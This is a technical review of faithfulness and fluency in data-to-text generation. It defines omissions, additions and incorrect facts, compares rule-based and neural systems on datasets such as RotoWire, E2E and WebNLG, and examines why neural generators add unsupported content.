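# Faithfulness and fluency in data-to-text generation: what it shows about measuring and building honest AI

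## What is data-to-text generation, and what do faithfulness and fluency mean in it?

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of prose from structured data, such as a table of match statistics, a product record or a series of temperature readings. It belongs to natural language generation, the branch of artificial intelligence that produces text. Its input is at least partly non-textual, whereas machine translation and summarisation start from existing text.

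Newsrooms were early users of data-to-text generation. In March 2014 the *Los Angeles Times* was the first newspaper to report a minor earthquake near Beverly Hills, within three minutes of the event, because a program had inserted the incoming measurements into a prewritten text. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) describes this case and many others, including football reports, forecasts for offshore oil platforms, and summaries of patient data from neonatal wards. *Neural Methods for Data-to-text Generation* (Sharma, Gogineni and Ramakrishnan, 2024) reports that Bloomberg News produces a third of its content with an in-house system.

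A doctor or a trader who reads such a text may never look at the numbers behind it, so both its fluency and its faithfulness matter. Fluency is how grammatical and natural the text is, regardless of the data. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text states only what the data support, and states it correctly. A text can be high in one and low in the other.

### One source, four texts

The structured input to a system is its source. A common format is the triple, which holds one fact as subject, predicate and object. Here is a small source about an airport in Texas:

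- (Abilene Regional Airport, city served, Abilene)
- (Abilene, is part of, Texas)
- (Abilene Regional Airport, elevation above sea level, 546 metres)
- (Abilene Regional Airport, runway length, 2,195 metres)

The city and state triples are a shortened version of a sample in Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*; the elevation and the runway length are there for illustration. Four systems might turn the source into these texts:

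| Kind of output | Text |
|---|---|
| Template text | Abilene Regional Airport serves the city of Abilene. Abilene is part of Texas. Abilene Regional Airport is 546 metres above sea level. The runway of Abilene Regional Airport is 2,195 metres long. |
| Fluent and faithful | Abilene Regional Airport, which serves the Texas city of Abilene, lies 546 metres above sea level and has a runway 2,195 metres long. |
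| Fluent, with an addition | Abilene Regional Airport, the busiest in the region, serves the Texas city of Abilene. It lies 546 metres above sea level and has a runway 2,195 metres long. |
| Fluent, with an omission | Abilene Regional Airport serves the Texas city of Abilene and lies 546 metres above sea level. |

The template text comes from four fixed sentence patterns with blanks for the names and numbers. It is faithful and complete, but it isn't good prose. The fluent and faithful text states the same facts in one sentence that a person might have written. Calling the airport the busiest in the region is an addition, which is content that nothing in the source supports. Leaving out the runway is an omission, which is source content that should be in the text but is missing. Giving the runway length as 2,915 metres would be an incorrect fact, which is source content that the text reports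 wrongly.

Huidrom (2025), in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, merged the error schemes of fifteen earlier papers into one that distinguishes errors by how an editor would fix them. An editor fixes an omission by adding words, an addition by deleting them, and an incorrect fact, which Huidrom calls a "substitution", by replacing them. Under this definition, the 2,915 metres counts as one error rather than two (an omission of the right length plus an addition of a wrong one), because the text uses the number to express the runway triple and gets it wrong.

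"Hallucination" is the common name for both additions and incorrect facts. It doesn't include omissions, since a text that leaves something out has not invented anything. Huidrom prefers not to use the word because of its association with mental illness, but it is too well established to avoid.

Much of the literature sorts hallucinations by how they relate to the source. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict it. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of the wider field, defines extrinsic hallucinations as statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) has the standard data-to-text example of an intrinsic hallucination, in which the generated text gives a team's win–loss record as 18-4 but the data show 18-5. The 2,915-metre runway would also be intrinsic, while "busiest in the region" is extrinsic. Huidrom equates intrinsic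 hallucination with substitution and extrinsic hallucination with addition, so the two sets of terms roughly correspond.

Some bad sentences fit none of these labels. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) gave their annotators an example about the Nokia 3310 phone. The record lists three colours (black, blue and grey) and a display of 320 by 240 pixels. The example text says the phone was "produced in Finland", which can't be checked against the record, and gives the display as 320 by 320, which is incorrect. It also says the phone is available in black. This agrees with the record but leaves the reader thinking that black is the only choice. Kasner and Dušek labelled such phrases "misleading". Checking each fact separately would not catch them, which is one reason to distinguish faithfulness from honesty.

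### Fluency, coverage and truth

Fluency concerns a text's form, and faithfulness concerns its content. Huidrom distinguishes them by how a reader can find errors. Errors of content can be found only by checking the source, while a grammatical mistake or a clumsy phrase is visible in the text alone. To a reader who can't see the four triples, the text with the "busiest" airport reads as well as the faithful one. When Kasner and Dušek tried language models on their own data, the vast majority of the outputs were grammatical and in the right style, but they contained many factual errors.

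Coverage is the proportion of the source content that should appear in the text that actually does. Measuring it requires deciding what the text should include, which measuring faithfulness does not. A text based on four triples about an airport should usually include all of them. The data for a football match may include every pass and foul, and a report that listed them all would be useless. The sentence "Abilene Regional Airport serves Abilene" is faithful but covers very little, so a faithfulness score on its own favours short texts that make only safe claims.

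Faithfulness also differs from truth in the world. A text that says Abilene is in the United States is true and probably harmless, but it contains an addition, because none of the triples includes the country. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) makes the same point about extrinsic hallucination in general, noting that the extra statement may be accurate and still lack support in the source. A faithful text can also be false. If a clerk mistyped the runway length when entering it in the database, a faithful text would repeat the mistake, and a system that silently corrected it would be more truthful but less faithful.

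For tasks in which the input fixes the content, Huidrom holds that factual incorrectness is irrelevant and only the match between input and output counts. Huidrom's taxonomy does keep a category for output errors that stem from errors in the input, which is somewhat inconsistent with that rule. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues more generally that nobody should call an output a hallucination without first specifying the reference world, meaning the body of facts against which to check it. People can disagree about what the reference world is when a chatbot answers a history question, but in data-to-text generation it is the source, which anyone can inspect.

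### From source to sentence

How a system turns data into text determines where errors can enter. The classical design is a pipeline of stages. Gatt and Krahmer describe six, following Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale's work in the 1990s.

The first stage is content selection, which means deciding what information to include in the text. In a neonatal ward, for example, the data may be a continuous heart-rate signal in which only a few sudden drops deserve a doctor's attention. The next stage is putting the selected information in order. A match report might begin with the place and attendance, then describe the goals in the order they were scored. These early stages produce a plan for the text, but not yet its wording.

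Aggregation is deciding which facts to put in the same sentence. Gatt and Krahmer illustrate it with the fastest hat-trick in the English Premier League. Sadio Mané scored for Southampton after 12 minutes and 22 seconds, then at 13:46 and 15:18. Three nearly identical sentences would be tedious, so a system might merge them and write that Mané scored three times in less than three minutes. No single record contains that interval. The sentence is still faithful because it follows from the records by subtraction, which a person or program checking it must also do.

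The system then chooses its words, a stage called lexicalisation, which takes some judgement. For the timestamp 00:00, a system that writes weather forecasts could use "midnight", "late evening" or "evening", and professional forecasters differ on which to use. In a football report, "scored a goal" would be a poor way to describe an own goal. The system must also choose how to refer to things, for example as "Abilene Regional Airport", "the airport" or "it". This is called referring expression generation, and the expression should give readers enough information to identify the right thing without becoming tiresome. The last stage, realisation, handles the grammar: word order, verb endings, prepositions and punctuation.

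Different stages produce different errors. A fact dropped during content selection becomes an omission in the finished text, and a pronoun that refers to the wrong team makes the text state an incorrect fact. Errors can also arise from how the stages fit together. Gatt and Krahmer discuss the "generation gap", in which an early choice has unforeseen consequences later. For example, a sentence order that looked fine in the plan can turn out to be ambiguous once the system has written the sentences. When the source is raw sensor data, the pipeline also needs stages to find and interpret trends before it can select content.

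A template system skips most of this work. A person writes sentences with gaps in advance, such as "$player scored for $team in the $minute minute", and the program fills the gaps from the source to give "Ivan Rakitic scored for Barcelona in the 4th minute". The word choice and grammar are already settled, so at most the program decides which templates to use and in what order. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) credits these systems with built-in faithfulness and quick responses, but faults them for scaling badly, because each new kind of message needs a new template and football templates can't be used for weather reports. The faithfulness is built in only as long as the template fits the facts. If the Rakitic template is used for an own goal, the resulting sentence may well be false. More elaborate systems attach grammatical information to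 their templates or replace them with a full hand-written grammar. All of these are called rule-based systems, because their wording comes from explicit rules or templates.

A neural generator has no stages of this kind. It is a trained network that produces the text word by word (strictly token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one). The training data are pairs of a source *x* and a reference text *y*, which is a human-written text about that source. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so that the reference text becomes as probable as possible given the source. In symbols, it minimises

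L(θ) = −log p_θ(y | x) = −Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x)

where y_t is the word at position *t*. Each word depends on the source and on the words before it. Decisions about what to include and how to phrase it come out of the same calculation, and Sharma and colleagues describe the network as learning both jointly. Nothing in the formula measures faithfulness. The source enters only as a condition on the probabilities, and a word that is common in texts of this type can get a high probability whether or not any triple supports it.

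Large language models can generate text from data without task-specific training. A user gives a general model the source and an instruction, such as to describe the phone in one paragraph. A model used this way is called a prompted LLM. Hybrid systems combine a neural model with explicit rules or checks.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence about faithfulness comes from a few datasets, which pose quite different challenges for a system.

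| Dataset | Source | Text paired with it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | A handful of triples from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia | Short human-written description | 27,731 pairs |
| E2E | A few attributes of a restaurant | Short human-written description | 50,602 pairs |
| RotoWire | Statistics of a basketball game, running to hundreds of values | Game summary, 337 words on average | 4,853 games |
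| ToTTo | A Wikipedia table with some cells highlighted | One sentence about the highlighted cells | Over 120,000 examples |
| WikiBio | A Wikipedia infobox | Opening of the article, about 29 words on average | 728,321 pairs |
| QUINTD-1 | A record about weather, phones, ice hockey, health statistics or general facts | None | 1,000 sources |

The sizes of the five datasets with paired texts come from Sharma and colleagues. WebNLG has grown since the version they count, and Song and colleagues trained on 39,890 pairs from a later release. Systems don't have to select content in ToTTo, because people have already highlighted the cells to describe, whereas content selection is much of the difficulty in RotoWire.

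Reference texts can themselves be unfaithful to the data. In one E2E example that Sharma and colleagues reproduce, the source describes a restaurant called Loch Fyne, with French food at under £20. The human-written reference describes it as "providing wine and cheese at a low cost", though wine and cheese appear nowhere in the source. The problem is bigger in RotoWire, where Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that only 60% of the summaries' content can be traced to the data.

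QUINTD-1 has no reference texts, so an evaluator has to check the output against the source itself. Kasner and Dušek suspected that language models had already been trained on the published test sets, so between November 2023 and January 2024 they downloaded new records from public web sources, 200 in each of five domains. These sources are also much longer than a few triples. Song and colleagues found that they average 122 tokens for general facts from the knowledge base Wikidata, 335 for ice hockey, 1,280 for phones, 3,294 for weather and 3,742 for health charts.

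### Why the task suits the study of hallucination

Hallucinations are hard to count in open-ended text. If a chatbot writes an essay on Texan airports, a checker has to find out what is true of those airports, then decide whether a claim missing from the reference books is false or merely obscure. Data-to-text generation avoids this work because only the source counts as support for a claim. The source is also finite, so a checker can go through all of it, and machine-readable, so a program can do some of the checking. In the airport example, the checker looks for each of the four triples in the text, then looks for a triple that supports each claim.

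Real sources meet these conditions less well. Kasner and Dušek noticed that models tended to guess the units when a record lacked them. This does little harm when the temperature scale is obvious, but it matters for a wind speed that could be in kilometres per hour or metres per second. They added units to the records and removed fields such as identifiers and timestamps that kept appearing in the generated text, so how complete a source is depends partly on whoever prepares it. Length is also a practical obstacle, since a person cannot take in three thousand tokens of weather readings at a glance. And some words have no exact counterpart in the data. Gatt and Krahmer point out that a tall glass is shorter than a short man, so a table of heights is not enough to determine whether "tall" is faithful.

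## How do rule-based systems and neural generators compare when tested side by side?

Since 2017, several groups of researchers have run rule-based systems and neural generators on the same sources and compared the texts. These comparisons test the common view that rule-based systems write faithful but stiff prose, while neural generators write fluent prose that readers can't trust. In the earliest test, the rule-based system was far more faithful. By 2020, the best neural generators had caught up on short inputs, and the ranking depended on which systems were tested and how the annotators counted errors.

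### Basketball reports

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced the RotoWire dataset and compared several neural generators with a very simple template. The template produces an opening sentence about the two teams, one sentence for each of the six top scorers with the player's points, shooting figures and rebounds, and a fixed closing sentence. The neural generators learned from professional writers' summaries and could copy numbers from the table.

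To measure faithfulness, Wiseman and colleagues trained a program to extract facts from each text, such as a team's points total, and look them up in the table. On the test games, 99.3% of the facts from the template texts matched the table, compared with 71.8% for the best neural generator. The program makes mistakes, and even for human-written summaries the figure was only about 92%, but that is not enough to explain the gap. The program also extracted about 50 facts from each template text and about 13 from each neural one, so the template's high score does not come from short, cautious texts.

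The neural systems' errors were often obvious. One generated report opens with the Utah Jazz beating the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City, but a few sentences later it has the Rockets out-rebounding the Rockets 49–49 and winning at home.

The ranking reversed on BLEU, a standard score that measures how many word sequences a text shares with reference texts. The neural generator scored 14.49 and the template 6.78, so a researcher relying on BLEU alone would have chosen the neural generator, even though it got more than a quarter of its facts wrong.

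The template's 99.3% score also doesn't reflect a hallucination that appears in every text it produces. Each text ends by saying that one team will next play at home against the Dallas Mavericks and that the other will travel to play the Bulls, whatever the real schedule. Nothing in the table supports this. The extraction program misses the error because it looks for names paired with values such as points totals, which the closing sentence doesn't contain. The faithfulness of a rule-based system depends on the person who writes its rules, and here the writer copied a typical ending from the training texts.

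Wiseman and colleagues also asked people to count how many facts in each sentence contradicted the table. The average was 0.70 for the human summaries and between 1.16 and 2.31 for the neural generators. They left the template out of this study, so we can't tell from it how readers would have judged the template. *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (2021) takes the view that template sentences read well individually but make a stilted summary, because the template can't combine facts and always covers the same number of players. The template also did worse on baseball than on basketball, because a good baseball template is harder to write by hand.

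### Restaurant descriptions

The E2E Challenge was a competition on the E2E restaurant dataset, in which each source has three to eight attributes. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) compared the 20 main entries and a neural baseline. Five of the entries used rules or templates.

Crowd workers ranked the texts in two separate tasks. For "quality" they saw the attributes next to the text, so missing or wrong facts could lower a text's rank. For "naturalness" they saw only the text and judged whether a native speaker could have written it, which is close to fluency. Sheff2, a neural entry, came first of 21 for naturalness but shared last place for quality. Given a coffee shop called Clowns with a customer rating of 3 out of 5, it wrote that Clowns was "a pub near All Bar One". The sentence reads naturally, but it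 gets the type of venue wrong and leaves out the rating.

The most successful template entry in the *E2E NLG Challenge* was TUDA, by Puzikov and Gurevych. They noticed that most training texts mention the attributes in a similar order, so they wrote one general template in that order, with a few rules for dropping or rephrasing its parts. The work took a few hours. TUDA placed between second and fourth for quality and between fifth and tenth for naturalness (the ranges reflect statistical uncertainty). The winner for quality was Slug, a neural system that generates several candidate texts and penalises those that leave out an attribute.

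Dušek and colleagues then estimated in two ways how many texts had the right content. A script searched for known wordings of each attribute, and crowd workers marked missing and added information.

| System | Method | Correct according to the script | Correct according to crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA | Hand-written templates | 100% | 74% |
| Slug | Neural, with a check for missing attributes | 91% | 74% |
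| FORGe3 | Templates extracted from the training texts | 41% | 60% |
| Sheff2 | Neural, with no such check | 5% | 26% |

The two columns differ most for TUDA. The crowd workers marked 19% of its texts as having additions, which is hard to reconcile with a template that only fills slots. Dušek and colleagues did not check the workers' accuracy and expected some noise. But the script probably gives TUDA an advantage, because a list of patterns can easily cover a system with so few phrasings. So it isn't clear whether TUDA was more faithful than Slug or only as faithful.

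In both columns, systems of the same kind differ widely. FORGe3 is a template system, but its developers extracted the templates automatically from human-written texts, and Dušek and colleagues suspect that errors in those texts carried over into the templates. Neural entries that generated several candidates and checked them against the source did much better than those that didn't. All the entries in the bottom two groups for quality were neural systems without this kind of check.

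Puzikov and Gurevych had also built a neural generator, and they compared it by hand with TUDA and the competition's neural baseline on 100 development examples. They found 49 cases of dropped content in their neural generator's texts, 9 in the baseline's and none in TUDA's. Each neural system also changed facts in 4 cases. They were judging their own work, and their template reflected their idea of good grammar, but a dropped attribute is easy enough to see. Their neural generator had beaten the baseline on all five automatic scores, including BLEU.

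TUDA's weakness was its repetitive wording. With the restaurant names removed, its texts for the whole test set used 57 different words and punctuation marks, while a random selection of human descriptions, one for each source, used 542. The neural systems Slug and Sheff2 were also repetitive, using only 74 and 59. Neural generators of that time tended to settle on the most frequent phrasing in their training data. The template system TR2, which extracted its templates from varied human texts, used 399.

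A small student project offers some evidence that readers can also prefer templates for their style. Dunn, in *A Comparison of Data-Driven and Template-Based Approaches to Natural Language Generation*, had 91 judges, mostly students in Cape Town, compare pairs of short biographies. The judges rated the template texts clearer and easier to read than the neural ones in every comparison, and on average more natural. The neural system again scored higher on BLEU, 0.287 to 0.059, but it was weak even for its time. It couldn't learn to use the right pronouns, so Dunn added a rule to change "he" to "she" where necessary.

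The choice of inputs also favoured the template system. Dunn used only eight sources, the first eight in the test data for which the template system could produce a text. On a larger sample, it could handle only 76.6% of the entries because the rest had no matching template. The judges didn't rate faithfulness. The project therefore shows little more than that good templates can read better than poor neural text.

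### WebNLG in 2020

By the WebNLG competition of 2020, most teams no longer trained a neural generator from scratch. They started with a network such as T5 or BART, which had already learned from a large amount of general text, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the WebNLG examples.

Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues (2020), in *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task*, asked crowd workers to rate the English texts for 178 sources on scales from 0 to 100. Three workers rated each text for coverage, fluency, relevance (whether it describes only what is in the source, without additions) and correctness (whether it reports the source's facts correctly). The table gives the average scores for some of the systems and for the human reference texts.

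| System | Kind | Coverage | Relevance | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RALI | Rule-based | 95.2 | 94.8 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| DANGNT-SGU | Rule-based | 95.3 | 94.9 | 92.5 | 78.6 |
| FORGe | Rule-based | 92.9 | 93.8 | 91.8 | 82.4 |
| Amazon AI | Neural (T5) | 94.4 | 95.2 | 93.5 | 90.3 |
| OSU | Neural (T5) | 95.1 | 94.6 | 93.4 | 90.1 |
| NILC | Neural (BART) | 81.6 | 83.5 | 76.7 | 74.9 |
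| Reference texts | Human | 95.4 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 89.8 |

On coverage, relevance and correctness, the three rule-based systems are in the top statistical group with Amazon AI, OSU and the human texts. On fluency, the two T5 systems are level with the human texts, and the rule-based systems are 8 to 12 points behind. So the best neural generators wrote better prose than the rule-based systems with no measurable loss of faithfulness. This result is very different from RotoWire, but the task is also much easier because systems have at most seven triples to report and don't need to choose among them.

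Fine-tuning didn't guarantee good coverage or correctness on new categories of source. On categories in the training data, the fine-tuned NILC system scored 94.4 for coverage and 93.1 for correctness, as well as any other system. On new categories (films, scientists and musical works), its scores fell to 72.2 and 65.9. RALI and DANGNT-SGU scored slightly higher for coverage on the new categories than on the familiar ones, and Amazon AI's coverage hardly changed.

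But the stability of rule-based systems on new material can be misleading. FORGe, a grammar of about 2,000 active rules, could express the new types of fact in the test only because its developers had written a basic template for each one in advance. The template system in Dunn's study couldn't handle nearly a quarter of its inputs because it had no templates for them. A neural generator will produce text for an unfamiliar input, but the text may be wrong.

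The ratings are a fairly coarse measure. Castro Ferreira and colleagues identified 21 unreliable workers who had supplied about a quarter of the English ratings, then replaced most of those ratings and discarded the rest. Even after this, the human texts scored about 94 for relevance and correctness, which left little room at the top of the scale to separate good systems. A developer also can't learn from an average of 94 what went wrong, or how often.

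### Counting errors word by word

In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024) counted individual errors instead. They took 13 of the WebNLG systems, three rule-based and ten neural, and added two prompted LLMs, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. All ten neural systems had been trained for the task, nine of them by fine-tuning networks such as T5 or BART. Fifteen annotators, mostly researchers in language technology, each checked two texts from every system, for a total of 450 texts, 30 per system.

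The annotators highlighted the exact words at fault. They marked omissions in the triples, and additions and repetitions in the text. Sources with more triples offer more chances for error, so Huidrom and colleagues calculated error rates per triple:

error rate = number of errors ÷ (number of texts × average number of triples per text)

The table shows the rates and two simpler measures based on each system's counts. The last row uses the same published counts but leaves out NILC and Huawei, the two neural systems with the most errors.

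| Kind of system | Omissions per triple | Additions per triple | Mean errors per system | Texts with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (3) | 0.137 | 0.182 | 32 | 44% |
| Task-trained neural (10) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 43 | 49% |
| Prompted LLM (2) | 0.195 | 0.305 | 48 | 57% |
| Task-trained neural without NILC and Huawei (8) | 0.179 | 0.171 | 35 | 43% |

Repetitions were rare everywhere, at 0.022 per triple or less. Huidrom and colleagues conclude that rule-based systems make fewer content errors, that task-trained neural systems have better fluency and coverage but make more errors, and that LLMs need to improve most on additions.

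Scores from the 2020 competition support the claim about fluency, averaging 79.6 for the rule-based systems and 85.7 for the task-trained neural ones. But the coverage scores in the same table don't support the claim about coverage. They average 94.5 for the rule-based systems and 90.8 for the neural ones, and no neural system matches RALI or DANGNT-SGU. The word-level count also shows fewer omissions by the rule-based systems.

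The claim about errors depends heavily on two systems. NILC had 86 errors and Huawei had 64, together more than a third of the total for all ten task-trained systems. The other eight had between 25 and 42 errors, including the three rule-based systems, which had 27, 33 and 36. OSU, a neural system, had the fewest. Without NILC and Huawei, the neural systems' mean falls from 43 errors to 35, and they make slightly fewer additions per triple than the rule-based systems, though they still omit more.

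Dropping the two worst neural systems and none of the rule-based ones favors the neural group, and 35 is no more its "true" average than 43. But the change shows how much the average depends on the choice of systems. Both dropped systems were already near the bottom of the 2020 ratings. FBConvAI, which fine-tuned BART as NILC did, had 42 errors, less than half of NILC's total. If two neural systems built on the same network can differ by that much, a gap of 11 between the group averages is weak evidence about neural generation in general.

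The sample is also small. The share of texts with an error differs by about four percentage points between the rule-based systems and all ten task-trained neural ones. If the texts are treated as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about six points, so chance could easily account for it. The twelve-point gap between rule-based systems and LLMs has a standard error of about eight points, which makes it suggestive at most. Only one annotator checked each text, so we can't tell how many of the marks a second annotator would have agreed with.

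The high rate of LLM additions, 0.305 per triple, comes from 60 texts by two models that are now several generations old and were not trained for the task. GPT-3.5 made 13 omissions, about as many as each rule-based system, and 26 additions. Llama 2 made 24 omissions and 32 additions. These results fit the idea that a general chat model tends to elaborate on its source, but they can't be used to estimate the error rates of current models.

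### Why the rule-based systems had errors at all

Before the 2020 competition, Castro Ferreira and colleagues expected their FORGe baseline to do well on content because "there are no hallucinations in grammar-based systems". But the annotators in the 2024 study marked 13 additions in 30 FORGe texts, and 52 across the three rule-based systems. The very strict annotation guidelines probably explain much of this.

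For example, if the source gives an elevation as 610.0 and the text says "610 metres", the guidelines for numbers require the annotator to mark "metres" as an addition, because the triple has no unit. A person writing a template for elevations would naturally include the unit, and the same "error" would then appear in every text that used the template. The guidelines do allow converting 1,234 metres into 1.234 kilometres.

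The annotator treats names similarly. If a text refers to the AC Hotel Bella Sky Copenhagen as "hotel bella sky copenhagen", the annotator marks the full name as an omission and the shorter one as an addition, which makes two errors even though readers would understand the name. Writing "youth team" where the source has "youth club" also counts as two errors. If a text leaves out a triple, the annotator marks the subject, predicate and object separately, so one missing fact counts as three omissions.

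Some of FORGe's design choices would count against it under these rules. It removes the explanatory brackets that Wikipedia adds to ambiguous names, and it rewrites numbers and dates in a standard form. It also drops a triple if another one makes it redundant. When the source gives a person's date of death, for example, FORGe doesn't separately report that the person is dead. A human editor would do the same, but the guidelines would count this as three omissions.

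Some rule-based errors may be more than technicalities. DANGNT-SGU built its templates from the training texts by finding the words that resemble each subject and object and replacing them with slots. FORGe3 used a similar method in the E2E Challenge, and its templates apparently kept errors from the human texts. The same may have happened with DANGNT-SGU, but the error counts don't distinguish a faulty template from an added unit.

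Neural generators also write "metres" and shorten names, so the strict guidelines raise the counts for every kind of system, though it is unknown whether they raise them equally. If harmless differences make up a large part of each total, they could easily hide a real difference in the number of invented or wrong facts, or make one appear where none exists.

The double counting also affects the study's finding that omissions and additions are strongly correlated across the 15 systems, with a coefficient of 0.715. Huidrom and colleagues suggest that when neural systems leave out something expected, they may overcompensate by adding something unexpected. Double counting is a simpler explanation for at least part of the correlation, because each incorrect fact raises both counts. Under the guidelines, for example, a wrong date is both an omission of the right date and an addition of the wrong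 one. In Huidrom's taxonomy of errors, it would be a single substitution.

For systems built up to 2020, a developer choosing between the two approaches could predict fluency more safely than faithfulness. Neural generators usually read better, but on short sources their faithfulness ranged from equal to the best rule-based systems to far worse. On long tables, the only large comparison here is RotoWire, where the template system was much more factually accurate. The more dependable advantage of hand-written rules was that their failures were easier to foresee. A developer can find a missing template or a bad closing sentence before the system produces any text, whereas NILC's developers could have tested it on familiar categories and seen almost nothing wrong.

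## Why do neural generators say things that the source does not?

A neural generator that calls Abilene's airport the busiest in the region when the source does not may have learned from human-written texts that make similar unsupported claims. It may also have completed a common phrase without using the source, misread a long table, or been given a kind of fact that was missing from its training data. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing one part of a system at a time, and the evidence is strongest for unsupported claims in the training texts.

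### Unsupported facts in the references

The training loss is the negative log-probability of the reference texts given their sources, so it falls whenever the network gives more probability to what the references contain, whether or not the sources support it.

Suppose a dataset has many infoboxes with a name, a birth date and an occupation but no nationality, and 30% of their references mention a nationality anyway. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to such a mention. The average loss from this one choice is

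−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.3/p = 0.7/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 0.3. A network that rarely added a nationality, with p = 0.01, would have more than twice the loss (1.39 against 0.61). The best-fitting network therefore gives an unsupported nationality a probability of 0.3, and a larger network or more data of the same kind would only bring *p* closer to that figure. If the system samples from these probabilities, about 30% of its texts will mention a nationality. If it always picks the more likely option, none of its texts will. But if 60% of the references mentioned a nationality, always picking the more likely option would put one in every text.

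Real datasets can be worse than this example. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) found in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* that 62% of the references in WikiBio contain information that the infobox lacks. One reference describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but his infobox doesn't mention the band. WikiBio's creators automatically paired infoboxes with article openings, whose writers weren't trying to describe an infobox.

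*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) reports unsupported content in 20 of 50 human-written reference summaries and in 18 of 50 summaries generated by a version of the T5 network. None of the T5 summaries contradicted its chart. The samples are small, but the likelihood argument predicts this pattern.

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, tested how much of the hallucination on WikiBio comes from noisy references. Filippova estimated the noise in each training pair, sorted the pairs by noise into five equal groups, and put a tag for the group in front of each source. The training pairs and the network's design otherwise stayed the same. At test time, every source got the tag of the cleanest group.

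One noise estimate was the share of words in the reference that don't occur in the source. The other compared two networks, one trained with the sources and one trained on the texts alone. If the network without the source predicts a word better, the source probably doesn't support that word. Suppose a reference describes someone as "a french writer" and the source gives only the profession. After "a", the network with the source gives a high probability to "writer", while the network without it gives more probability to a nationality such as "french".

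Raters judged 51% of the ordinary network's sentences fully faithful, compared with 76% for the network with word-overlap tags and 66% for the one with tags from the two-network comparison. Coverage barely changed. Only the tags differed, so the gain must come from separating clean references from noisy ones. About a quarter of the sentences were still not fully faithful with the word-overlap tags. Some of these contained reasonable inferences, such as calling a person born in Paris French, and the noise estimates were imperfect, so these sentences are not all evidence of causes other than noisy references.

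In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) cleaned the E2E restaurant data instead. They left the human texts unchanged and used a script to change the sources. The script searched each text for known wordings of the attributes and rewrote the source to match. For example, if a text didn't mention the price, the script deleted the price from the source. They trained TGen, the E2E Challenge baseline, on each version of the data. The table gives TGen's errors on the original test set as percentages of the source attributes.

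| Training data | Additions | Omissions | Wrong values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
| Only additions fixed | 0.01 | 13.08 | 0.00 | 13.09 |
| Only omissions fixed | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 2.61 |
| Both fixed | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

These figures are for TGen without its reranker, a component that compares several candidate texts with the source and picks the best match. With the reranker, cleaning reduced the total from 4.27% to 0.12%.

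The improvement is large, but nearly all of it comes from fewer omissions. Additions and wrong values together rose slightly, from 0.17% to 0.41%. The likelihood argument applies to omissions too, since a network that learns from texts without the price will sometimes leave out the price. The experiment is therefore good evidence that generators reproduce the faults of their references, but it provides little evidence about hallucination, which was already very rare in TGen's output. Fixing only the additions in the training texts did reduce additions in the output, from 0.06% to 0.01% on this test set and from 0.34% to 0.02% on a cleaned one. Full cleaning reduced the total error of a different network, SC-LSTM, only from 31.51% to 29.37%, so most of its errors had another cause.

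Reference quality also seems to matter for larger and more recent models. Song and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B separately on WebNLG, E2E and KELM-Q1, a dataset whose reference texts were built automatically from Wikidata and Wikipedia. The KELM-Q1 version made the most errors in all five domains of QUINTD-1. On phones, for example, it averaged 1.86 errors per text, compared with 0.65 for the WebNLG version and 0.39 for the E2E version. But KELM-Q1 is also less than half the size of the other two datasets, so noisy references may not be the only reason.

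### Completing phrases without the source

The annotators of *ToTTo* (2020) took sentences from Wikipedia and deleted phrases that the table didn't support, such as "After winning the German under-23 100 m title". Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sticking to the Facts* that hallucination can still appear with clean references like these. They suspect that the cause is the decoder, the part of the network that produces the words.

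In the networks they studied, the decoder chooses each word from the sum of two vectors:

v_t = a_t + h_t

The vector a_t carries information from the parts of the source that the network attends to at step *t*, and h_t summarises the text so far. When a_t contributes little, the next word depends mostly on the preceding words, so the decoder works like an ordinary language model and continues with whatever usually comes next.

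Tian and colleagues give the example of Frank Lino, whose infobox contains his birth date, his birthplace and the photo caption "FBI surveillance photo". A standard neural generator called him "an American criminal defense attorney". The infobox gives no occupation, but "criminal defense attorney" is a common phrase. The human reference also adds an occupation of sorts, describing Lino as a member of the Bonanno crime family. References like this probably taught the network to put an occupation in that position, and the decoder's tendency to produce common phrases then led to a wrong one.

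To measure the source's influence on each word, they changed the attention mechanism so that source information could enter only through a_t, then calculated

A_t = ‖a_t‖ ÷ ½(‖a_t‖ + ‖h_t‖ + ‖v_t‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The score lies between 0 and 1. Words that the source supported typically scored 0.6 to 0.9, and hallucinated words 0.2 to 0.5. Words such as "born" and "is" also scored 0.2 to 0.5, because they belong to the sentence pattern and need no support. A low score is therefore a warning sign only for a word that conveys a fact, and the correlation doesn't prove that weak attention caused the error. Later work has used such signals to suppress additions during decoding.

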